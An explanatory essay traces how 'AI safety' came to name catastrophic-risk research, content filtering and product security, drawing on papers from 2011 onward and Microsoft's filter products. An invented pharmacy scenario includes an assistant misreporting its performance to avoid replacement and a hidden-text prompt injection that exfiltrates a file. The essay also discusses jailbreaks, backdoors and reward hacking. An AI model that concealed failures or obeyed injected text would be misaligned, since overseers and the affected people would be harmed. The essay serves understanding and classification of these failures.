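# How the phrase "AI safety" came to cover input filters and product security

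## One phrase, several problems

AI safety is the usual name for work that aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Researchers, software companies and governments all use the phrase, often for different work. Someone with "AI safety" in their job title may study how to prevent human extinction, or may maintain the program that stops a shop's chatbot from swearing at customers.

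In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini found no agreed rule for which research topics count as AI safety. The simplest rule would include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that many researchers would probably accept this rule if asked, yet the field often treats work on biased algorithms or privacy as marginal.

### Four senses and their neighbours

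In its catastrophic-risk sense, "AI safety" means preventing extinction, loss of human control or mass casualties from advanced AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. People could also cause mass casualties by misusing AI, for instance if a system helped an untrained person make a biological weapon.

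In the content sense, "AI safety" means stopping a model from producing hateful, sexual, violent or otherwise harmful material. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, which learns from huge amounts of text to write text of its own. *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, by the security practitioner Thacker, defines the phrase this way and gives bomb-making instructions and racist remarks as examples. It uses a different word, alignment, for preventing AI "from killing us", so work on extinction risk falls outside its definition of AI safety.

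In its product-security sense, "AI safety" means protecting an AI product and its data from attackers and leaks. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), by China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists "AI safety risks" that include the theft of a model's inner workings and office workers typing business secrets into a chatbot.

The engineering sense comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes how system-safety engineers have spent decades reducing the risk of physical harm to an acceptable level. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international standard that *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and measures risk by the probability and severity of harm. A type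 of aircraft can therefore be safe and still crash once in many million flights, but somebody has to decide what crash rate is tolerable.

*Alignment*, a related term, means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Those intentions can conflict, and Bengio and colleagues note that the term may refer to the wishes of developers, users, a community or society as a whole. In product writing, alignment often means only training a model to refuse harmful requests.

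*AI security* is the defence of AI systems, their data and their users against deliberate attack. Governments also use the term for national-security risks that come from AI. Cisco (2025), a large seller of network and security equipment, also includes accountability in its definition of AI security. It observes that researchers, policymakers and practitioners do not define "AI safety" or "AI security" consistently. *Trust and safety* is the internet industry's name for the departments that police content and abuse on platforms.

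A *filter*, or guardrail, is software that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks, edits or flags it. A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. *Prompt injection*, which is easily confused with jailbreaking, hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user or operator. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but may be the victim of a prompt injection, since the attacker doesn't need to use the chat. *Data-leak prevention* covers tools that detect confidential information and stop it leaving an organisation.

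### Six failures of one assistant

The following example is invented. An online pharmacy, which also supplies care homes, buys an AI assistant that runs on another company's servers. The assistant chats with customers, reads the support inbox and can send email. Staff use it too. Over one month, six things go wrong.

1. A customer complains about a late parcel, and the assistant calls him an idiot.
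2. Another user spends an evening on a role-play about a chemistry teacher, until the assistant explains how to make a toxic gas from household products.
3. An email arrives with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward a care home's file to an outside address. It does so.
4. A programmer at the pharmacy, stuck on a bug, pastes in several thousand lines of the company's private source code.
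5. A parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a small child. The assistant replies with the adult dose.
6. The pharmacy starts trying out a rival product. The assistant writes a weekly report on its own performance, and it begins to leave out the complaints that it handled badly. Its working notes connect the omissions with the plan to replace it.

| Failure | Cause | Does anyone intend harm? | Who is hurt | Usual remedy | Team responsible | Senses of "AI safety" that cover it |
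|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Insult | The model learned abusive language from its training text | No | The customer, and the pharmacy's reputation | More training; a filter on replies | Trust and safety, or the product team | Content |
| 2. Toxic gas instructions | Jailbreak | Perhaps; the user may be malicious or only curious | Anyone the gas reaches | Training the model to refuse; filters; watching for repeated attempts | The model developer's safety team; trust and safety | Content; product-security, if a jailbreak counts as an attack; catastrophic-risk, if the method could kill on a mass scale |
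| 3. Forwarded file | Prompt injection | Yes, the sender of the email | The care home, its residents and the pharmacy | Limits on what the assistant may send; a person's approval; screening of incoming text | Security | Product-security |
| 4. Pasted source code | An employee's shortcut | No | The pharmacy | Data-leak prevention; rules for staff | Security or compliance | Product-security |
| 5. Wrong dose | The model presents a false answer as fact | No | The child | Testing before release; a ban on dosage questions; a pharmacist's check | Engineers and clinical staff | Engineering; content, where a company counts false medical advice as harmful material |
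| 6. Concealed failures | Training that taught the model to keep its place rather than report honestly | No person does; whether a model can intend anything is an open question | Customers with buried complaints; with a far more powerful system, possibly everyone | Alignment training; tests for deception; records that the assistant cannot edit | Alignment researchers at the developer; the pharmacy's managers | Catastrophic-risk; engineering |

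Nobody dies because of the sixth failure, but it falls under the catastrophic-risk sense because the same behaviour in a much more capable system could deprive people of the warnings they would need to correct it. The behaviour has some basis in fact. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) mentions that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to shutdown.

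Specialists who classify such failures would dispute several cells of the table. Thacker's glossary puts the toxic gas example under AI safety because the model said something dangerous. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) sorts by intent and treats a deliberate bypass of a model's safeguards as a security problem. Bengio and colleagues define AI system safety to include harm from malicious misuse, which puts the example back under safety.

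The pasted source code fits almost none of these definitions well. Lin and colleagues reserve "AI security" for intentional attacks, but the programmer was not attacking anything. The assistant did not malfunction either. Cisco's definition is about protecting AI systems, whereas the pharmacy needs to keep its own code out of somebody else's AI system. In practice, the security department handles the case because it already has the tools.

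Different causes can also lead to the same injury. If the white text in the email had contained an instruction to double every dose, the child would have suffered the harm of the fifth failure through the cause of the third. Lin and colleagues give the example of a hijacked self-driving car, where a security breach ends in a crash. The remedies partly overlap too. Filters help with the insult, the gas and sometimes the email, but a filter that catches source code does nothing about a dishonest weekly report. Developers now stack several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this layering across training, release and later monitoring, and records that prompt-injection attacks succeeded less often as 2025 went on.

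Real incidents show why the teams differ. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, covers both accidents and attacks. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa recommended a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl, though nobody had tampered with it. In another case, an AI trading agent reportedly transferred 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, after someone fed it fraudulent prompts. People investigating an attack have to find out how easily others could repeat it and how many already know the method, because publishing the details too early may help other attackers. A report on the Alexa case doesn't need that caution. The post nonetheless treats security as a subgroup of safety, with malicious people as an added difficulty.

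### Two words in English, one in Chinese

English has separate words for safety and security. Aviation safety deals with engines that fail, while airport security deals with passengers who carry bombs. The Center for AI Policy calls English one of the few languages that make this distinction. German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Chinese *anquan* (安全) each cover both ideas. The Chinese word matters most here because China writes many of the world's AI standards and exports many of its models.

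Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), complains that "AI safety", "AI security", "cybersecurity" and the engineer's "functional safety" all use the same Chinese root, *anquan*. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, thinks Chinese engineers understand the difference, but they have to explain it each time, and forms, checklists and indexes do not record it. In one hypothetical example, the makers of a self-driving car argue that it can cope with every hazard they have identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and changes how readily the car reacts to what it sees. If the review papers use *anquan* for both problems, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards was complete, and not ask for evidence about the update check. Zhao records no actual review that failed this way, but the mechanism is plausible. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for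 safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word familiar from guarding people and buildings, for security.

A document's English title can also depend on who translates it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, sets requirements for chatbots and other services that generate text, images or sound. The Chinese drafters used "security" in its English title, but translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, chose "safety", reasoning that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. Both choices have some support in the text, which requires providers to check their models for backdoors (hidden flaws that an attacker can trigger later) and requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks.

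According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), that list begins with violations of "core socialist values", including threats to national unity, which a foreign reader would not expect from either English word. The article also examines a pledge that major Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. Its Chinese title has only *anquan*, while the English version promises "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had read the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project doubts this, partly because ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the new standards. Their involvement is suggestive, but it is clearer evidence of what the companies must do in China than of what they meant by the pledge. The standard is also aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion,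 so one would expect it to put political content first.

A foreign reader can just as easily make the opposite mistake of taking *anquan* to mean only censorship. TC260's framework includes risks close to all six of the pharmacy's failures in a single list: discriminatory content, help with weapons, leaks through deceptive interactions, staff who enter internal data, false output, and AI that tries "to seize control from humans". Its official English text switches between "safety" and "security". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), which discusses the framework's second version, warns in a note that *anquan* often blurs extreme risks with cybersecurity and the control of political speech. It also finds that this version says more than the first about weapons and about keeping humans in charge.

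A government that wants to know what a Chinese partner has agreed to therefore has to read more than the title. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the American and British AI safety institutes, uses "safety/security" when translating titles and describes what each body tests. One testing platform, FlagEval, has a "safety and values" category that checks whether a model slanders the Communist Party, helps with cyberattacks or discloses private information.

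Names also have consequences within a single language. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field affect what its members read, who works with whom, and which experts take part in political discussions. Thacker has a more everyday worry, that job seekers cannot tell from an advertisement what the job is. If the pharmacy advertised for a head of AI safety, it might get applicants who could each deal with one or two of its six failures and had never thought about the rest. They might learn from one another, or compete for the same budget under a title that gave the directors very little information. It is not clear whether using one name for all six helps or hinders the work on each.

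## How researchers named and widened the field, 2011 to 2022

### From Friendly AI to safety engineering

In the 2000s, people who worried about very powerful AI often called their subject "Friendly AI", a phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes a Friendly AI as one whose actions on the whole benefit humanity. The institute at first hoped to build one. It later turned to the dangers of advanced AI, and in 2012 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

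Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, preferred a name from engineering. In October 2011 he presented a paper titled *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach* at a philosophy conference in Thessaloniki. In the abstract, he calls it misguided to let machines make ethical decisions or to give them rights. He proposes "a new science of safety engineering" instead, and challenges researchers to build systems that can prove they are safe even while they repeatedly improve themselves.

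The short form appeared soon afterwards. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Yampolskiy and Fox announce a field that they "will term 'AI Safety Engineering'", and a few lines later they mention "AI safety research" as if it already existed. They list eleven existing names, among them roboethics, cyborg ethics and artificial morals, and complain that most of the papers only argue over which school of human ethics to install in a machine. In their view, none of those schools would restrain a machine far more intelligent than people. Humans keep their promises partly because they fear punishment and gain from cooperation, but a machine that could evade the police and needed nothing people could offer would have neither motive.

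One proposed remedy was confinement, which meant keeping the AI in sealed hardware and asking it only questions whose answers a person could check. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and asks the AI which to try first. A bad answer would delay the cure by three years, and a reply of one bit per option leaves little room for a hidden message. Yampolskiy had framed confinement as a computer security problem, so security techniques were part of the catastrophic-risk sense of "AI safety" almost from the start.

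Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, credit Yampolskiy with coining the phrase "AI safety" in 2010 and, to the best of their knowledge, with being the first to use it in a peer-reviewed publication. The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke. They allow that someone may have used the phrase informally before, and a footnote cites a 1995 engineering journal article with a similar title, "Safe AI—is this possible?". The idea is older than the phrase. In 1994 Weld and Etzioni called on AI researchers to formalise Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must not harm humans, and Yampolskiy and Fox trace the beginnings of their field to work from 1998 onwards. Yampolskiy has a fair claim to the phrase, but safety engineering was already an established profession, and engineers had used the word "safety" for decades.

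### The adoption around 2015

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and later a founding research director at Britain's AI safety institute, believes that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by widening it to include things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This is one participant's recollection, and Krueger words it as an opinion.

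The people most worried about catastrophe were already using "AI safety" in a broad sense before 2015. In August 2014, MIRI (2014) applied the term to both ordinary software and hypothetical superhuman systems. The article is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can pursue goals across a very wide range of situations. But it argues from the difficulty of testing existing programs, and from the harder case of a Mars rover that nobody can steer directly from Earth. It calls AGI "an extreme manifestation of many ordinary AI safety challenges". MIRI cared most about the challenges that were not ordinary, such as the possibility that an AGI might choose actions that make it look safer to its inspectors than it is. The article uses a narrower term, "AGI safety", for those challenges.

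Krueger's account of the motive has some support. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker recall that the field's early critics regarded it as science fiction or pseudoscience, and they estimate that only about 100 people in the world worked on it full-time in 2016. A small field facing such criticism had good reason to want a sober name. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also report that most top researchers had come to accept the term "AI safety". They cite eleven web links, including one to a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, and one to a news report on research grants funded by Elon Musk. These links cannot establish which term most researchers used, but several date from 2015 and 2016, which fits Krueger's timing.

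### What counted as an accident

Krueger's example of the broadening is a paper by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, define an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". The designer had a task in mind, and the system that was supposed to do it produced harmful and unexpected results. Nobody has to die, and the system does not have to be especially clever. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office, and it can go wrong in five ways:

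- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check each decision.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out mopping strategies, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
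- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two problems come from giving the system the wrong goal. In the third, the goal is right, but it is impractical to check often whether the system is meeting it. The last two arise during learning, when the system has had too little experience or the wrong kind.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discusses side effects using a cleaning robot, but the problem could also matter to someone worried about superintelligence. A designer cannot list every vase the robot must not break. The designer could instead penalise the robot for any change to the room, in proportion to the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. But a robot trained in this way would also resist changes made by other people. It is better to compare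 the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, although "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. A cleaning robot that will not let anyone move a chair is a nuisance, but the same flaw in a system with much more control over the world would be very close to what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) feared.

Amodei and colleagues mostly leave that last step to the reader. They think researchers can discuss accidents productively without "extreme scenarios" such as superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, which can lead to needlessly speculative arguments. They place MIRI in a "futurist community" whose work is more philosophical than their own. They also expect the same problems to become more important as AI becomes more capable, and believe practical work on them will help with both short-term and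 long-term risks.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" partly supports Krueger. It plays down catastrophe, although it had links to the group that worried about it, since co-author Paul Christiano had funding from a Future of Life Institute grant. But the paper also gives a scientific reason for its focus, which is that researchers could begin experiments on these problems at once. Its authors would have written much the same paper whether they wanted to be taken seriously or believed that small accidents were good practice for large ones. The paper also mentions that "AI safety" was already a common name for accident prevention in public discussion, so it can hardly have been the first to widen the term's meaning.

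The paper was also narrower than its reputation suggests. Amodei and colleagues set aside privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related topics, though they called research on them urgent. They distinguished security problems, such as a criminal fooling a face-recognition system, from abuse, such as a criminal training a system to break into websites, and neither is an accident. Of the pharmacy's six failures, their definition covers the insult, the wrong dose and the dishonest weekly report. It excludes the toxic gas and the forwarded file, because both depend on a person who deliberately steers the assistant towards harm. "AI safety" now covered milder harms, but not yet those caused by attackers.

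### Cybersecurity and the standard of zero

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, writing a few months later, did consider attackers. They say a safety mechanism doesn't work if it can't withstand malicious people. In their view, cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to make sure that no attack gets past the safeguards.

The authors distinguish AI safety from ordinary security by how much harm a failure can do. After an ordinary security breach, someone loses money or privacy, occasionally a life, and the defenders get another chance. The authors consider failures of present-day, specialised AI similarly moderate, but a superintelligent system might leave nobody to learn from the first mistake. They also hold that every security system eventually fails, so they believe nobody can meet the standard they set for AI safety. They conclude that confinement and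 similar measures will at best delay a failure. Yampolskiy (2018) repeated the contrast in a journal article, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*.

The sharp distinction between the two fields depends on the premise that control of a superintelligence is all or nothing. If a safeguard could fail partly, or slowly enough for people to notice, the fields would be less distinct. Yampolskiy had also named his field after safety engineering, but safety engineers accept a tolerable crash rate, which is far from a demand for zero failures.

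In the 2016 paper, Yampolskiy, who says he coined "AI safety", already counted offensive or unsuitable content among the failures that the field should study. The paper's timeline of sixteen AI failures since 1959 includes a Microsoft chatbot that became abusive on Twitter, an email program that suggested inappropriate replies and a filter that failed to remove unsuitable material from a children's video app. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker treat these as early warnings, and remark that with more general AI "hurt feelings will be the least of our concerns". Their claim that failures are growing exponentially is weak, since ten of the sixteen date from 2015 and 2016, when journalists were paying far more attention to AI.

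### The search for narrower names

While "AI safety" was spreading, some of the people using it were looking for a narrower term. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, supplied "value alignment problem" in *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay of 14 November (Russell, 2014). It referred to the problem of building machines whose goals match human values. At least one earlier paper, from 2002, had used "value alignment" for AI, but few people cited it.

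MIRI's staff recall that Russell suggested the term to them in conversation that year. MIRI and Russell both wanted to replace "Friendly AI" now that the field was becoming established, and both disliked "the control problem", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used. MIRI's draft research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but used "aligned" by 20 November. Yudkowsky later argued that "control" sounds as though the machine is already heading the wrong way and somebody must struggle against it. He also argued that "safety" suggests something added afterwards, whereas engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that do not fall down.

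"Alignment" took a few years to become the name of a community. Christiano renamed a blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment* sometime between 2016 and 2018. The researcher Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened that July. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the usual term for technical work on extinction risk, and that it was more specific.

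The meaning of "alignment" broadened, if it was ever narrow. MIRI's 2014 agenda reserved "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Russell had a wider range of machines in mind from the beginning. Russell's 2014 essay already mentions relatively unintelligent systems, and Russell (2017) repeated in conference slides that "subintelligent" systems in human surroundings need value alignment too, and that companies have strong economic incentives to provide it. Those incentives are a good commercial reason to work on alignment, separate from any concern about extinction.

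Yudkowsky and Christiano also meant different things by "alignment". Yudkowsky used it for the whole subject of how to develop advanced AI so that running it has good results. Christiano used it for getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants, and objected that under Yudkowsky's definition nearly everyone in AI could claim to work on alignment, including people who only make systems more capable. Participants still disagree about which meaning came first. In 2023 Burden and colleagues, in a history of work on extinction risk, called any AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular person, institution or humanity as a whole. Under that definition, a shop's chatbot that follows the shop's instructions is aligned. Krueger describes a researcher who claimed to work on alignment and not on "that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said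 the opposite five years earlier.

"Existential safety" was a more deliberate attempt to fix a boundary. Critch and Krueger (2020) begin *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* by observing that no technical research agenda they know of discusses extinction from AI explicitly and at length. One reason they suggest is that most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, which researchers find easier to explain. This agrees with Krueger's account of 2015, though it is hardly independent evidence. The complaint about dilution came later, and in 2020 he and Critch called the overlap "a feature, not a bug" because it could lead to useful collaborations.

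They use the new term to distinguish threats to humanity's survival from ordinary safety problems, since "AI safety" had covered both. They write that the systems of 2020 are too limited to threaten humanity but do cause ordinary safety problems, such as crashes of self-driving cars. A solution to such a problem may also work on more powerful systems and so contribute to existential safety, or it may fail on them and leave people with a false sense of security. Problems that few would call safety problems, such as unfair decisions by algorithms, could also become matters of survival if AI came to govern much larger affairs. On this view, judging whether a piece of research helps to prevent extinction requires asking whether its method would still work on a much more capable system, whatever the research is called.

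Critch and Krueger chose extinction as their test because it is fairly concrete and nearly everybody agrees that it would be bad. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) loosened this test slightly by also covering catastrophes that leave people alive but permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could achieve. The term "AI existential safety" is also long, and people in the field complained that listeners shortened it to "AI safety" and then thought of self-driving cars.

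### Attackers come inside the term

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) widened the broad term again. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written *Concrete Problems*. The paper defines its field as research that helps people benefit from machine learning (ML), with an emphasis on long-term risks and on "long-tail" risks, which are rare events with very large effects. It divides the work into four areas, and alignment is only one of them.

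| Area | What it covers | Examples the authors give |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstanding unusual events and deliberate attacks | A stop sign printed on a shirt; malware altered to get past a detector |
| Monitoring | Detecting misuse, hidden flaws and unexpected abilities | Use of a model for weapons research; a model that can write bomb instructions |
| Alignment | Giving systems goals that reflect human values | Feeds that serve users' wellbeing; agents that seek power |
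| Systemic safety | Using ML to make the surroundings of AI safer | Repairing insecure code; detecting cyberattacks |

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) treats security and abuse as central topics, whereas Amodei and colleagues had listed them as neighbouring ones. It describes, for example, a backdoor attack on a face-recognition system. An attacker uploads a few doctored pictures to a public website, and a developer collects them as training data. The system then works normally, except that it lets anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery into the building. The paper also covers content. It recommends testing new models for the ability to produce illegal or unethical material, and finding ways to make a model forget what it should not know. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which surveys both agendas, likewise finds that the later one gives "safety" a wider scope.

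Hendrycks and colleagues give a technical argument for putting attacks and alignment under one heading. Developers often train one neural network by having another network score its behaviour. Training pushes the first network towards whatever scores well, including outputs that the scoring network wrongly rates as good. An attacker who searches for a picture that fools a face-recognition system exploits the same kind of error. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want the scoring network to withstand attack even when no human attacker is involved. If they are right, a method from security also bears on whether an advanced AI pursues the goals its designers intended. The argument works well for research on robustness, but it is a much weaker reason to count software that repairs insecure code as AI safety. They justify including that software on the separate grounds that criminals could take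 over an AI system through the ordinary programs around it.

Tactics also influenced the choice of contents. In a later post, Hendrycks explained that the paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk", and he went through many of the same areas again as ways to reduce that risk. This is stronger evidence than Krueger's recollection because Hendrycks was describing the framing of his own paper. But it concerns 2021 and does not show that Amodei and colleagues had the same thought in 2016.

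All of these papers came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and created a mass market for chatbots and for products to restrain them. Several of the authors worked at Google or OpenAI, but they were proposing research, not selling filters. So some of the people who brought insults, attacks and illegal content under the name "AI safety" feared catastrophe. They widened the term partly to gain a hearing and partly because they thought the problems were connected. The name now covers more than they brought in. For example, the pharmacy's pasted source code has no obvious place in any of the four areas of 2021.

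## How filters and data protection came to be sold as AI safety

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, other companies soon wanted chatbots for their own customers. They needed to stop the chatbots from abusing people and from leaking any company files they were connected to. Content moderators, model developers and computer-security firms could each deal with part of the problem, and each group had its own vocabulary. Between May 2023 and March 2024, much of their work came to be called "safety".

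### Four steps in ten months

Platforms that publish users' posts had trust and safety departments long before chatbots. Microsoft had moderated content for decades, from Xbox forums to its Bing search engine, as one of its vice presidents recalls in Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*. Microsoft's *Public Preview* (24 May 2023) offered software that detects hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm material in text and images, so that human moderators have less to review. The notice does not mention chatbots. Microsoft named the service Azure AI Content Safety, after its cloud business, Azure. "AI" in that name referred to the software used to moderate what people posted. But the same software can also recognise abuse in a chatbot's reply, since that is text too.

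*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. She says that academic researchers first defined the problem of safe algorithms, that trust and safety teams built on their research, and that this work "always included a broad definition of safety". If she is right, moderation already counted as safety work, and nobody had to extend the catastrophic-risk sense of the word to cover it. Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade only a small group worried about catastrophe used the phrase "AI safety", while people who studied bias or surveillance thought they worked in other fields. They may both be right, because Nelson is mainly describing who did the work and Albergotti who used the phrase. Microsoft's notice of May 2023 contains "content safety"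 but never "AI safety" as a separate phrase.

Chatbot developers had meanwhile begun training their models to make some of the moderator's judgements. A model that has only learned to continue text will continue almost anything, so developers train it further on requests that it should decline. Meta's July 2023 paper on Llama 2 calls this "safety fine-tuning". People wrote risky requests together with suitable answers, and a second model, trained on human comparisons of answers, scored the chatbot's replies for safety. Christiano and Amodei, who were thinking about much more powerful systems, had helped develop this method of training on human comparisons in a 2017 paper, and Meta used it to train a chatbot not to help with crimes.

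Jailbreaks then gave developers a reason to defend these refusals. Another July 2023 paper, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, is titled *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* ("LLM" is short for large language model). Steinhardt had worked on both *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved Problems*, so at least one person brought the vocabulary of the older research to the new problem. Microsoft added jailbreak detection to its moderation service that November, according to its *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*. If a refusal is a safety measure, it is reasonable to call whatever protects it one too, but detecting attackers is also ordinary work for a security department.

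A chatbot that can only talk does harm only through what it says, but once a company connects it to email and documents, a hidden instruction in an incoming message can make it act. Microsoft's *Announcing new tools in Azure AI* (2024), published on 28 March, warned that attackers could make a system produce harmful content or send out confidential data. It called these "security risks" and, two sentences later, presented the company's remedies as help with "AI quality and safety challenges". In the press, Davalos (2024) also called the new tools "safety features" in *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff*.

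Security firms had sold protection against theft and leaks for years without calling it safety. They now had customers who wanted chatbots to be polite as well as secure, and they could offer both in one product. None of these small steps required anyone to set out to take over the phrase "AI safety". However, most of the dated evidence comes from one company, and others may have taken the steps in a different order.

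### How a filter works

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant runs on Microsoft's cloud. Going by Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a customer's message would pass through these stages:

1. Classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, read the message before the assistant does. They score it for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Another classifier can give a yes-or-no verdict on whether the message is a jailbreak attempt.
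2. The software compares each score with a threshold. If a score reaches the threshold, the pharmacy's application receives an error instead of an answer.
3. If the message passes, the assistant writes a reply.
4. The classifiers score the reply in the same way, and the software withholds it if a score is too high.
5. A further check searches the reply for personal information, such as a patient's address, and filters it out.

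Microsoft's *Transparency Note* defines four scores. The standard setting, which Microsoft gives in the documentation for its model service, blocks the upper two.

| Score | Label | Typical content | Standard setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | A sensitive subject in a medical, scientific or journalistic context | Passes |
| 2 | Low | Prejudiced opinions, stereotypes, offensive language | Passes |
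| 4 | Medium | Insults or intimidation aimed at an identity group; some promotion of harm | Blocked |
| 6 | High | Explicit and severe abuse or harmful instructions | Blocked |

The odd numbers are missing because Microsoft can shorten a 0-to-7 scale by merging each odd score with the even one below it.

Microsoft uses "you are an idiot" as an example of harmful content and gives it a score of 2. On the standard setting, the insult would still reach the pharmacy's customer with the late parcel. The pharmacy could lower its threshold to 2, but this would also block more harmless messages. Microsoft recommends that kind of adjustment, and suggests a lower threshold for a children's game than for a game for adults.

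The classifiers rate how offensive or dangerous the language is, and they don't check whether a dose is correct. A parent's question about a painkiller is medical, so it should score 0 on this scale, and so should a polite reply that mistakenly gives the adult dose. Microsoft offers a separate "groundedness" check that compares a reply with documents supplied by the customer. It might catch the mistake if the pharmacy had supplied the dosage leaflet. Microsoft gives no general accuracy figure for its harm classifiers because results depend on the customer's data and purpose. It advises customers to have people review the decisions.

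Filters now check actions as well as conversation. For agents, models that can operate other software, Microsoft has added two checkpoints that are still in preview. One examines what the agent is about to send to a tool, and the other examines what the tool returns. At the pharmacy, the email with the white text would arrive as a response from the inbox tool, and forwarding the care home's file would require a call to the email tool. The software could stop the theft at either checkpoint.

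All these checks need software that reads what enters and leaves the model. Once a company has installed it, checking for card numbers as well as slurs is a fairly small addition. This is probably a large part of why vendors sell the checks together. It doesn't explain the name "safety", and some vendors prefer "security".

### Microsoft: from Content Moderator to Foundry Safety

Microsoft already had an automatic moderator, Azure Content Moderator, before 2023. It gave yes-or-no labels such as "profanity" or "adult", and its AI classifiers worked only in English, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. Microsoft deprecated it in February 2024, named Content Safety as the replacement, and will retire it on 15 March 2027.

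The replacement's origins were more mixed than the notice of May 2023 suggests. Microsoft first introduced it inside Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models, and relied on it to release chat features in Bing and in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The software offered to moderators was therefore also a chatbot filter. The notice is better evidence of how Microsoft first advertised the product to a wider market than of what its engineers had in mind.

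The finished version went on sale on 17 October 2023. In a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing General Availability of Azure AI Content Safety*, Han (2023) now advertised it for both "user-generated and AI-generated content". Han warned businesses that harmful content could damage a brand's image, lose users' trust and lead to legal trouble. Early customers included the oil company Shell and a school chatbot in South Australia. Even so, the five intended uses listed in the Transparency Note are all for older kinds of platform: social media, online shops, games, news sites and video sharing. The suggested tasks include keeping readers' comments civil and screening out fake product reviews.

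In November 2023 the service added a jailbreak detector and a check for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics and recipes. A model that recites a song creates a legal problem for its owner, but it is hardly unsafe in the content sense. A related check looks for source code copied from public collections. Microsoft may require customers to use the code check to be covered by its copyright commitment, a promise to defend them against certain claims.

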